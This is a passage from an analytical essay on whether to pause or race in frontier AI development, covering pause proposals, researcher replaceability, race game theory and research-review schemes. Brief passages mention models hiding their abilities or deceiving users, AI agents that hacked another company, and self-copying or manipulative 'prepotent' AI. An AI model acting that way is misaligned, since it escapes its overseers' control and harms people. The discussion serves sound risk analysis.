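Waiting may teach the team nothing if nobody will settle the important disputes until it's too late. Even then, at Irving's 50% risk, the team should refuse to build now, because building gains 5 on average and loses 25, so it is worth −20. This differs from the table, where a team that learns nothing by waiting should have built at once. At Irving's odds, the choice is between waiting and giving up entirely, and waiting is better if it has more than a one in five chance of revealing the truth.

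Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure, closer to 10%, needs a reason to expect that researchers would learn something from a pause. The most convincing reason is that when it becomes "too late" depends on how fast companies build AI. Irving expects superintelligence within about two or three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. Researchers who can't settle a dispute in three years might find it easier with fifteen.

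Irving wants to use the time partly for theory. Resolution plans to combine mathematical models with small experiments that imitate problems expected once AI exceeds human ability. Its researchers could help without proving that a superintelligence would be safe. If they showed that one family of training methods fails in a particular way, companies would know what to abandon. The plan's weakness is that a mathematical model can leave out the most important feature of real systems, and researchers would have no superintelligence to check it against.

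Researchers could also study existing models, which they could still do during a pause in training new ones. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that researchers urgently need better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. The case for building the next model therefore depends on whether it would teach researchers something they couldn't learn from existing ones. That is plausible for some questions, such as how a more capable model hides its abilities, but a developer can't assume it for every training run.

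Waiting may also reduce the danger without revealing whether the original system was safe. In the example, even if the team learned nothing, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would make building after the wait worth 6, compared with 4 for building now. Some of the most useful improvements might be to institutions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes using a slowdown to set up checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents. Christiano similarly thinks companies should probably slow down until they have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping will matter most.

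The losses from waiting matter as much as the benefits. Irving believes that society has barely begun to use existing models well, and that people would keep finding better uses for them even if training stopped for ten years. If so, we would lose less from a pause than it seems. Halving the loss in the example, from 1 to 0.5, would lower the required chance of learning from one in five to one in ten. But Irving admits that stronger models would do more, so a pause would still hurt patients whose diseases only a stronger model could cure.

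All of this assumes the team would act on what it learned. If it would build the system even after discovering it was dangerous, learning the truth has no value, and waiting is worth only 3. Iterative deployment depends on the same assumption, so a company that says it is learning from each release should be able to say what result would make it cancel the next one.

### Whether a delay can be undone

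The argument for keeping a choice open works only if people can later choose to build. A company that pauses can usually start training again, but its competitors may have caught up by then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before the next closest developer reached the same level. A company that gave up its lead for six months of research would want to be fairly sure that six months was enough.

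Governments can also struggle to lift restrictions. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and more than fifty years passed before a president ordered the regulator to repeal the ban. An AI pause could last just as long if officials lost interest, or if companies profiting from existing models lobbied to keep new ones off the market.

In the example, suppose waiting is certain to reveal the truth, but there is some chance that a ban becomes permanent even if the system is safe. Waiting is still better than building now unless that chance exceeds 44%. If waiting has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, the limit falls to 23%. Those probabilities are high for a permanent ban, but not absurd, so supporters of a pause should care how it would end. Even so, people in 2060 could repeal a foolish ban from 2027, so the delay would be reversible for humanity, though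 not for the patients who had died in the meantime.

Some opponents of early regulation use option value to argue for delay. Laws are hard to remove, so they think governments should wait for better evidence before passing any. But governments may lose the option to stop AI development while they wait. Scher and colleagues warn that dangerous AI could become harder to control if computing hardware spreads, supply chains loosen or AI starts to speed up its own development.

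### The proposal for an international halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Governments don't have to share that expectation to join the proposed agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades.

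A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor training runs above 10²². Companies could still use existing models, but they couldn't train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that training requires, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site.

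Some features of the plan would help keep both choices open. Parties could raise or lower the limits as they learned more, and they could do so quickly because few countries would have to agree. Tracking the chips would also allow governments to enforce a later halt, so it would be useful even if they set looser limits at first.

However, the plan would restrict what researchers can learn as well as what they can build, because it would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. If OpenAI is right that developers learn most from new models, a halt would cut off the best source of evidence. The loss would be smaller if Irving is right that models below human level can't settle the question, but the parties would then have to rely heavily on theory when deciding whether to resume.

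Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They judge that risk smaller than the risk on the present course. It still deserves a lot of weight, because a government that used its control over chips to entrench itself might be very hard to remove. Enforcement could also include disrupting projects in countries that refused to comply, so Manson's worry about precautions that cause catastrophes is realistic.

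The plan may not be feasible. Its designers acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist, although they think the plan would work technically if countries adopted it today. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, disagrees about the technology. He tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped, and that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two countries' leaders to act only after an AI disaster with a large death toll, such as a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Learning by building in this way would kill many people, and it assumes that people can recover from the first disaster.

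If governments agreed to a halt, they would need to know when to end it. The plan is meant to show how countries could act on a 2025 public statement that called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. AI researchers disagree so much that they might never reach a consensus, even if someone found a safe method. A less demanding standard, such as a risk limit checked by an independent body, would make the halt easier to end, but the body would need better evidence about the odds than anyone has now.

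## Whether it matters that others will do the work anyway

Without an international halt, a researcher who refuses to help with a dangerous training run can expect someone else to take their place. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped create. When people asked how he could have spent his career on something he now feared, he replied, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", according to NDTV's *The Insider's Warning*.

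People who still build AI make the same argument about the future. If the owner of an overloaded ferry is going to send it out in a storm, the passengers are safer with an experienced captain than with a drunk one. The experienced captain may think that nobody should sail, but he protects no one by staying on shore. A careful AI researcher can likewise say that a training run will go ahead anyway, so they should judge their participation by whether it makes the run safer.

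### What changes when one person leaves

*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a researcher did not. The captain's argument depends on it completely, because if no other captain will take the job, his refusal keeps the ferry in port.

Few people are perfectly replaceable. When a researcher leaves the field, companies have to offer slightly more money to attract another, and at the higher price they hire slightly fewer people. If workers and employers respond equally strongly to pay, each departure shrinks the field by about half a person. (Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't shrink it at all.)

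Replacing someone also takes time. If 1,000 researchers set a company's pace, leaving one post empty for six months delays the company by about four hours. If a year of extra safety research would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, four hours would cut it by about one in 200,000, which saves 40,000 lives on average. This figure assumes that the company would otherwise be the first to build an AI capable of causing extinction. It also leaves out the roughly 30,000 people who die every four hours, some of whom a successful AI might have saved.

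The most influential researchers have the weakest grounds for claiming that they are replaceable. A company that pays a researcher millions of dollars a year presumably doubts that the next candidate would do as well.

Replaceability also reduces the good that a careful person can take credit for. If a safety researcher has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and whoever would otherwise have the job has a 25% chance, then taking the job raises the chance of finding the flaw by five percentage points. Someone who says that the harm would happen without them, but the good wouldn't, needs a reason to treat the two differently. One reason might be that a company has hundreds of applicants who can speed up training and only a few who can detect deceptive behavior in a model.

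In an online exchange, a commenter asked Remmelt Ellen, who encourages insiders to gather information about their employers, whether AI companies should hire less capable or less worried people for safety jobs. The obvious answer, no, assumes that good safety work makes the world safer. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum essay about work inside the companies, disputes that assumption. It argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them. If so, a less capable replacement might be preferable. That seems plausible for work that makes a model more useful to customers, but much less so for a test that leads a company to cancel a launch.

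### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

A getaway driver can't defend himself by showing that the robbers had another driver ready. When a firing squad shoots an innocent prisoner, each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died without his shot. If that excused them, none of them would be to blame for the death.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a family to support who can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but he knows that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges only by outcomes should tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do.

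But if George would really slow the research down, the people those weapons might kill would surely want him to take the job. It would be odd for him to refuse in order to avoid taking part himself, and to call this respect for the victims. One could also ask what the people at risk from AI would want. A farmer in Malawi who understood the situation would want a company to keep a researcher who finds dangerous flaws. She would have no similar reason to want it to keep one who makes its models more capable, unless that work gave a careful company an advantage over a careless one.

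George can't use this defence if he works as hard on the weapons as the other man would have. A researcher who stays because they are more careful than their replacement has to act differently from the replacement, for example by objecting to a dangerous run or refusing to work on it. Such objections can be effective. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear losing staff who conclude they work for the bad guys. Someone who stays for years and never objects has probably made no more difference than the person they kept out would have.

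### Why some people stay and others leave

A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in an online discussion that capabilities work there reduces existential risk on balance, but estimated a chance of around 25% that it is a terrible mistake and does enormous harm. The same researcher thought that capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

If the researcher has a 25% chance of being wrong, the work has a positive expected value only if the harm it does in that case is less than three times the benefit it brings when the researcher is right. Work that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million if the researcher is right, and raise it by one in a million if the researcher is wrong, lowers it on average by one in two million. If the work would raise the chance by four in a million in the bad case, the researcher should stop. Someone who believes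 in moral limits would instead ask whether a person may take a 25% chance of doing enormous harm to strangers who never agreed to the risk.

Critics in the discussion argued that good intentions don't excuse people who ignore a known danger. The researcher accepted that many employees of AI companies may be guilty of something like negligence, but thought it misleading to call them evil, since most don't believe their work does such harm. That is a fair point about character, but it does little to help someone like Hubinger, who believes the danger is serious and has to defend the choice to do the work.

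Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and motives of AI systems, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late 2026. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He would leave if he didn't believe his own work directly reduced the risk, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports, and he doesn't expect his leaving to stop the companies from building. Nanda's reasoning is sound if his contribution is as hard to replace as he thinks. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to distrust what she said because the company pays her. Her warning applies to every reason for staying, since a large salary makes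 all of them more attractive.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's interview series, left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, spoke to a disproportionate number of people from safety teams, and had released only 12 of its 22 interviews. The series therefore shows how some worried people reason, but not how common their reasoning is.

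Researchers also leave for reasons unrelated to extinction. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

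At Stanford in November, Coxon said, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he raised the possibility of going back. He had also kept his OpenAI shares, which he agreed were "blood money", and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. He was applying the argument from replaceability to his money, since the shares will exist whoever owns them. But owning them gives him a financial stake in the work he condemns.

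His doubts don't account for the attention a resignation can attract, which the argument from replaceability usually leaves out too. Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher, but Coxon's resignation post received more than 100 million views, and an employee who kept quiet could hardly have drawn that much attention to the danger. A resignation may matter more as a warning to other people than as a loss of labour. The effect won't last, though, because the tenth researcher to resign is unlikely to get the same attention.

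Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, rejects the whole calculation. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her rule is too strict, because it would condemn someone whose research persuaded the company to abandon a dangerous model. But respected employees who worry about AI's dangers do make a company look more trustworthy, and those who stay should count that as an effect of staying.

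### Whether a careful company should lead

Coxon compares the companies' reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. Interviewed in WVIA's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he describes a company that sees a rival working towards superintelligence, decides it can't stop the rival, and concludes that it must get there first and do it safely.

Anthropic's chief executive gives a more careful defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). He says his "Race to the Top" is the idea that a successful, careful company can make its rivals more careful, rather than a plan to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He believes a company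 run this way can make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. He also admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but makes the whole field move faster.

A careful company can lower the risk of catastrophe by launching a superintelligence before a careless one does, but its competition can also bring the launch forward. In an invented example, the careful company would launch with a 15% risk, the careless one would launch at the same time with a 20% risk, and each extra year of safety research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. If the careless company would have launched two years later without competition, its risk would have been 16.2%, so the careful company still helped. If it would have launched three years later, its risk would have been 14.6%, and everyone would have been slightly safer without the careful company.

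Nobody knows by how many years Anthropic has sped up or slowed down AI development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and he doesn't think its standards are high enough to justify that. He also points out that Amodei himself says a company can influence others from second place. Amodei thinks the influence is weaker there, but a company in second place also does less to speed up the leader.

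The argument can justify founding one company after another. *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto's commentary on Coxon's resignation, describes the industry's history as a chain in which people founded OpenAI so that DeepMind wouldn't win, Anthropic so that OpenAI wouldn't, and xAI so that Anthropic wouldn't. Even if every founder had been right to think their company more careful than the last, each would have added another competitor to the race.

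Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In a June blog post, quoted in Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the company explained the change by arguing that everyone could be less safe if slowing down lets "the least cautious actors" catch up.

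If two equally advanced companies each promised to pause only when they had a significant lead, both would keep going, however worried they were. The promise would therefore lapse in a close race, just when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Olson complains that under this logic nothing could make Anthropic stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That answers her only if Anthropic says what evidence would change its mind. It would also have to say how large a lead is enough, since Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was already describing Anthropic in September as the company winning the race.

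### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to race or hold back. A company that races alone wins a prize worth 10, and if both make the same choice they share the prize equally. If there is a catastrophe, both lose 50. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 16% if both race. If both hold back, each has an expected payoff of 5 − 0.02 × 50, or 4.

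| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −5, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets −5 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and −3 instead of −5 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get −3, although both would have got 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

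If every company that races pays a penalty of more than 2, holding back becomes each company's best choice whatever the other does. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the penalty has to be more than 4. Governments could also tax or share the winnings. If that brought the prize below 6, neither company would want to race. Between 6 and 8, trust would be enough, because each would hold back if it expected the other to.

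Companies can also build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly. A company that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the first round, then loses 7 in every later round once the other company stops cooperating. The prospect of those losses doesn't deter a company if the first to break the agreement wins for good. According to Olson, the software executive Amjad Masad describes a belief that the first model to improve itself rapidly "might be the last". He expects bottlenecks that would take years to solve. If he is right, AI companies have much less reason to fear losing everything to a rival's brief lead.

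The companies could also escape the dilemma by taking their own warnings more seriously. Suppose each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of 50. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 0 by racing. If B races, A gets −10 by holding back and −11 by racing. Holding back is then better for A whatever B does, even without a treaty. Geoffrey Irving seems to make a similar point. SMARTmania says he told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far their problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally.

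This result assumes that A makes the race more dangerous by joining it. If B is careless and A's involvement would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, then fear of catastrophe gives A a reason to race. A company that gives this reason has to show that its participation makes catastrophe less likely, because sincere fear alone doesn't establish that. If both companies believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

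### How honest mistakes can start a project

A dangerous project can go ahead even if nobody is racing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how in their 2016 paper "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity". In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

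The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person is likely to have made a mistake. If a project is dangerous and each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰

or about 65%. No group has to be reckless or greedy. Each is right nine times out of ten, but the other nine can't stop the one that gets it wrong.

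Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group defer to the groups' collective judgement. If the ten groups in the example voted and needed six votes to proceed, they would approve the dangerous project about once in 7,000 times. If the project were safe and each group had a 90% chance of recognising this, they would still approve it 99.8% of the time.

A group that can't arrange a vote can still treat the others' reluctance as evidence about whether the project is safe. If it starts out 50% confident that the project is safe, and its own test, which is right nine times out of ten, gives a favourable result, its confidence should rise to 90%. An unfavourable result from another group's equally good test should bring it back to 50%, and a second should lower it to 10%.

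Voting works less well when groups make the same mistakes. AI companies hire from the same universities, and their researchers read the same papers and use similar tests. If all ten groups were always right or wrong together, the dangerous project would have a 10% chance of going ahead with or without a vote. Employees who own shares in their companies may also all be too optimistic, so there is good reason to give outsiders a vote.

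A race also makes it hard to infer competitors' beliefs from their behaviour. The vaccine researcher could have learned a lot from his colleagues' silence, but a company that sees four rivals training larger models learns much less, since they may think the work is dangerous and be doing it only because everyone else is. To use the remedy, the companies would have to ask each other what they believe.

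A rule of always deferring has another drawback. It would have kept Coxon quiet, because a researcher who goes public against colleagues' wishes also acts alone. But his resignation didn't impose a decision on anyone. Similarly, a company that wrongly refuses to build something leaves every other company free to build it, while one that wrongly launches a superintelligence may leave no one free to do anything. The case for deferring is therefore much stronger for a group that wants to go ahead than for one that wants to stop.

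### Whether coordination removes the excuse

By July 2026 many insiders had shared their concerns with one another through an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned of "a real risk" that development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). A copy of the letter's signature list from 28 July has 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

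Thompson observes that most of these people then went back to work and built more powerful AI. They weren't necessarily being hypocritical, because both companies in the game would rather hold back together than race together, and each still races. But the letter makes it harder for a signatory to use the excuse that nobody at the rival companies wants to slow down.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

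- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. In the game's terms, evaluators make cheating easier to detect but don't penalize it. The second step needs other companies and, Amodei says, government support, because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman agreed in reply on the need to pace frontier AI development. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*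 reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

If governments enforced an agreement, nobody could defend a prohibited run by saying that others would do it anyway. They would have to argue that the run itself was worth the risk, as some people would. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits of AI and partly because he thinks people can build it safely. Those reasons would still apply if every rival agreed to stop. An agreement would therefore distinguish people who build only because of the race from people who would want to build without it.

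Until then, anyone who relies on the race as an excuse has a strong reason to help end it. The November essay takes a step towards this by proposing legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. However, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which the government could halt a training run only by proving an imminent risk to a court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days. He doubts that even a credible 10% chance of extinction in the following year would clearly be enough. If his reading is right, Anthropic, which says it can't safely stop alone, also proposed rules that would make it very hard for the government to halt training at all AI companies.

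Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made his own appeal in November, warning that people could lose control of superintelligence and saying that a good future probably required "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions", Common Dreams reports. An appeal to a whole industry lets each company wait for the others to act. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied to Wang that he had never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

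Wang could instead have promised that Meta would stop training models above a stated size as soon as its main rivals did the same and inspectors could check. Meta would have lost nothing by offering if the rivals refused, and if they accepted, none of them could have gone on saying that the others left it no choice.

Employees could make the same kind of promise without waiting for their companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that in November many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their most capable internal models were safe to release, and some debated whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace 533. If each signatory promised to refuse a certain kind of training run once 500 colleagues had promised the same, nobody would have to take the risk alone, and the company could no longer count on someone else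 to do the work.

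## How research is reviewed for catastrophic risk in practice

Researchers who promise to refuse a dangerous training run need a way to recognise one. A review can help by making someone describe what could go wrong before the work goes ahead. Reviewers have tried this with individual papers, grant applications, experiments on viruses and, since the summer of 2026, the training of frontier models.

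### Reviewing a single study

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reviews 29 directions in AI research. For each, it describes how the work might help humanity survive, what existing research it could build on, and how it might backfire. Critch and Krueger remark that they would have had "a very empty document" if they had left out every direction with possible bad side effects.

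Critch and Krueger worry most about what they call *prepotent* AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which nobody could stop, even if everyone agreed to try. Such a system wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, just as a virus doesn't have to be cleverer than an animal to kill it. They name three abilities that might be enough to make an AI prepotent: doing scientific research without help, copying itself very fast, and manipulating people on a large scale. A reviewer can ask whether a project would bring AI closer to any of them.

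A reviewer also has to separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deploying it. Suppose a team works out how to make an AI assistant do exactly what its owner wants. That knowledge should help later researchers. But if companies release millions of these assistants before anyone understands how they interact, each might serve its owner well while together they do great harm. The danger then depends on what companies release and when, which the team can't control.

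Critch and Krueger call their method "highly rudimentary", and it doesn't produce a score or a decision. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives researchers writing safety papers a list of 15 questions. Seven ask for a written answer, and eight have a box to tick, where a tick is usually a warning sign.

One of their worked examples is adversarial training. An attacker can make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture very slightly, so this method trains the classifier on the most damaging changes it can find. The table shortens the questions and answers.

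| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| 1. How does the work reduce existential risk? | Advanced AI may exploit flaws in the goals people give it, and this could make those goals harder to exploit |
| 2. Which dangers does it reduce directly? | AI gaming a flawed measure of success, or aggressively doing the wrong thing |
| 3. Which indirect factors does it improve? | Layered defences, the cost of safety features, monitoring, safety culture |
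| 4. What disaster could it prevent? | An AI with power over many lives chases a high score instead of what people want |
| 5. Are the findings fragile? | No |
| 6. Is it implausible that any system could greatly outperform people at the task? | Yes |
| 7. Does it depend heavily on human reliability? | No |
| 8. Does it strongly reduce capability or economic value? | Yes |
| 9. How does it help safety more than capabilities? | It makes models more secure but less accurate and more expensive to train |
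| 10. How might it speed up dangerous AI? | This method doesn't, but related work has improved language models |
| 11. Does it advance ordinary capabilities tasks? | No |
| 12. Does it help with general goals, such as reasoning or following instructions? | No |
| 13. Does general intelligence predict skill at the task? | No |
| 14. Does it improve safety by improving capabilities? | No |
| 15. Is there anything else to mention? | Most real image classifiers don't use it because of the costs, which may fall |

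Adversarial training does well on questions 11 to 14 of the worksheet because it doesn't make models more capable, but few companies use it because it makes models less accurate and more expensive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make ChatGPT possible, is a safety technique that companies were eager to adopt, but it would get a tick on question 12, which counts helpfulness and following instructions as general capabilities. A reviewer who rejected every method with a tick in that part of the worksheet might approve mainly methods that few companies use.

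Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unusual images. A researcher who improves detection only by making the classifier more accurate hasn't added any safety beyond what general progress in accuracy would have brought anyway.

The main weakness of the worksheet is that authors judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for one of their own papers, about teaching AI agents to behave morally in text games. They admit there that they sped up some widely used software for running language models, but they left the box for general capabilities empty because similar tools already existed. This is the replaceability argument again, and it may be correct, but an outsider would be better placed to judge it.

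### Whether safety research is exempt

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks it would be a serious mistake for reviewers to worry about capabilities research but let safety research through. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from the power that artificial superintelligence would give people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. The knowledge that lets a machine design medicines would also let it design weapons. If one company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, someone else can remove the safeguards or build a model without them.

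Alignment work makes AI more useful and pleasant, so it attracts customers and investors. Nielsen gives the example of RLHF, which made ChatGPT far more polite and so contributed to the commercial race that followed. He concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere in society.

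Nielsen's argument is persuasive about work that mainly improves a product. It is weaker as a case against alignment research in general, because a superintelligence that nobody can control could kill everyone before governance has a chance to improve. Nielsen accepts that control may be necessary, but he compares people who focus on it to a swimmer who trains only her arms for the Olympics. The comparison suggests that society should spend more on the rest of the problem, but it doesn't imply that work on control should be cut.

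Two of the three philosophers who wrote *AI Survival Stories* also helped to write a more radical paper. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would die in the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI:

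1. A serious safety failure will eventually happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

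Safety measures might prevent the failure altogether, but they would have to work extremely well. If a low fall does one unit of harm and a high fall does 100, and reaching the top has no value, the chalk is worth giving only if it leaves less than a 1% chance of a fall. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can be that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because causing destruction takes much less precision than preventing it. Even if safety measures usually kept up with the danger, one temporary lapse could lead to catastrophe.

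Their third premise is the most doubtful. It is plausible for a measure that lets a developer carry on despite a problem, but not for one that leads the developer to stop. If a test shows that a model is deceiving its users and the company cancels the model, the test has kept AI less powerful. By contrast, a stronger barrier around the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026, without better monitoring, might have prevented the attack but left OpenAI unaware that its agents would attempt one. A later, more capable model might then have broken through. Reviewers should therefore ask whether safety research will help developers discover failures or only postpone them.

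### Trials of ethical review

In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the harm their work could do. In a passage Critch and Krueger quote, the group compared computing to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society.

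The conference received about 9,500 papers. According to its programme chairs, about 9% had no such section, and most of the others had one of roughly 100 words. Technical reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and specialists in ethics reviewed the 13 flagged papers that were otherwise strong enough to accept. The chairs rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

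Those 11 decisions show that a conference can do more than collect statements. But 100 words leave little room to analyse a catastrophe, and the conference told authors it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement. In 2021 NeurIPS kept the separate ethics review but replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asks authors, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is easier to complete and check, though an author can probably answer "yes" after writing even less.

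Conference review also comes too late to prevent some harms. By the time reviewers read the paper, the researchers have built the model and may have published it online. Stanford University tried reviewing projects before they started. Under its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, researchers had to go through an ethical review before they could receive grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

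Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines, including medicine, philosophy and computer science, then approved the plan or asked for further discussion. This filled a gap in the usual ethics review of American research, which protects a study's participants. Federal rules tell review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so a board could approve a study that is safe for its participants even if the results might endanger other people.

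In a 2021 PNAS paper, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. All of them were willing to go through it again. These survey results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and there was no comparison group. They also provide little evidence about whether a panel could stop a project that researchers badly wanted to pursue.

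Stanford's review process works because researchers need the grant money. A frontier developer doesn't apply for grants, but it could withhold computing power from a team planning a training run until reviewers approved the run. Unlike Stanford's panel, reviewers inside the company would have the same employer as the team and might own stock that would rise in value if the model succeeded.

### What biologists did about dangerous pathogens

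Biology offers a closer parallel to AI research. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose response to flu resembles ours. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities are often called *gain-of-function* research. Critics said the work might cause a pandemic, while the teams' supporters said it would help people recognise one that was coming.

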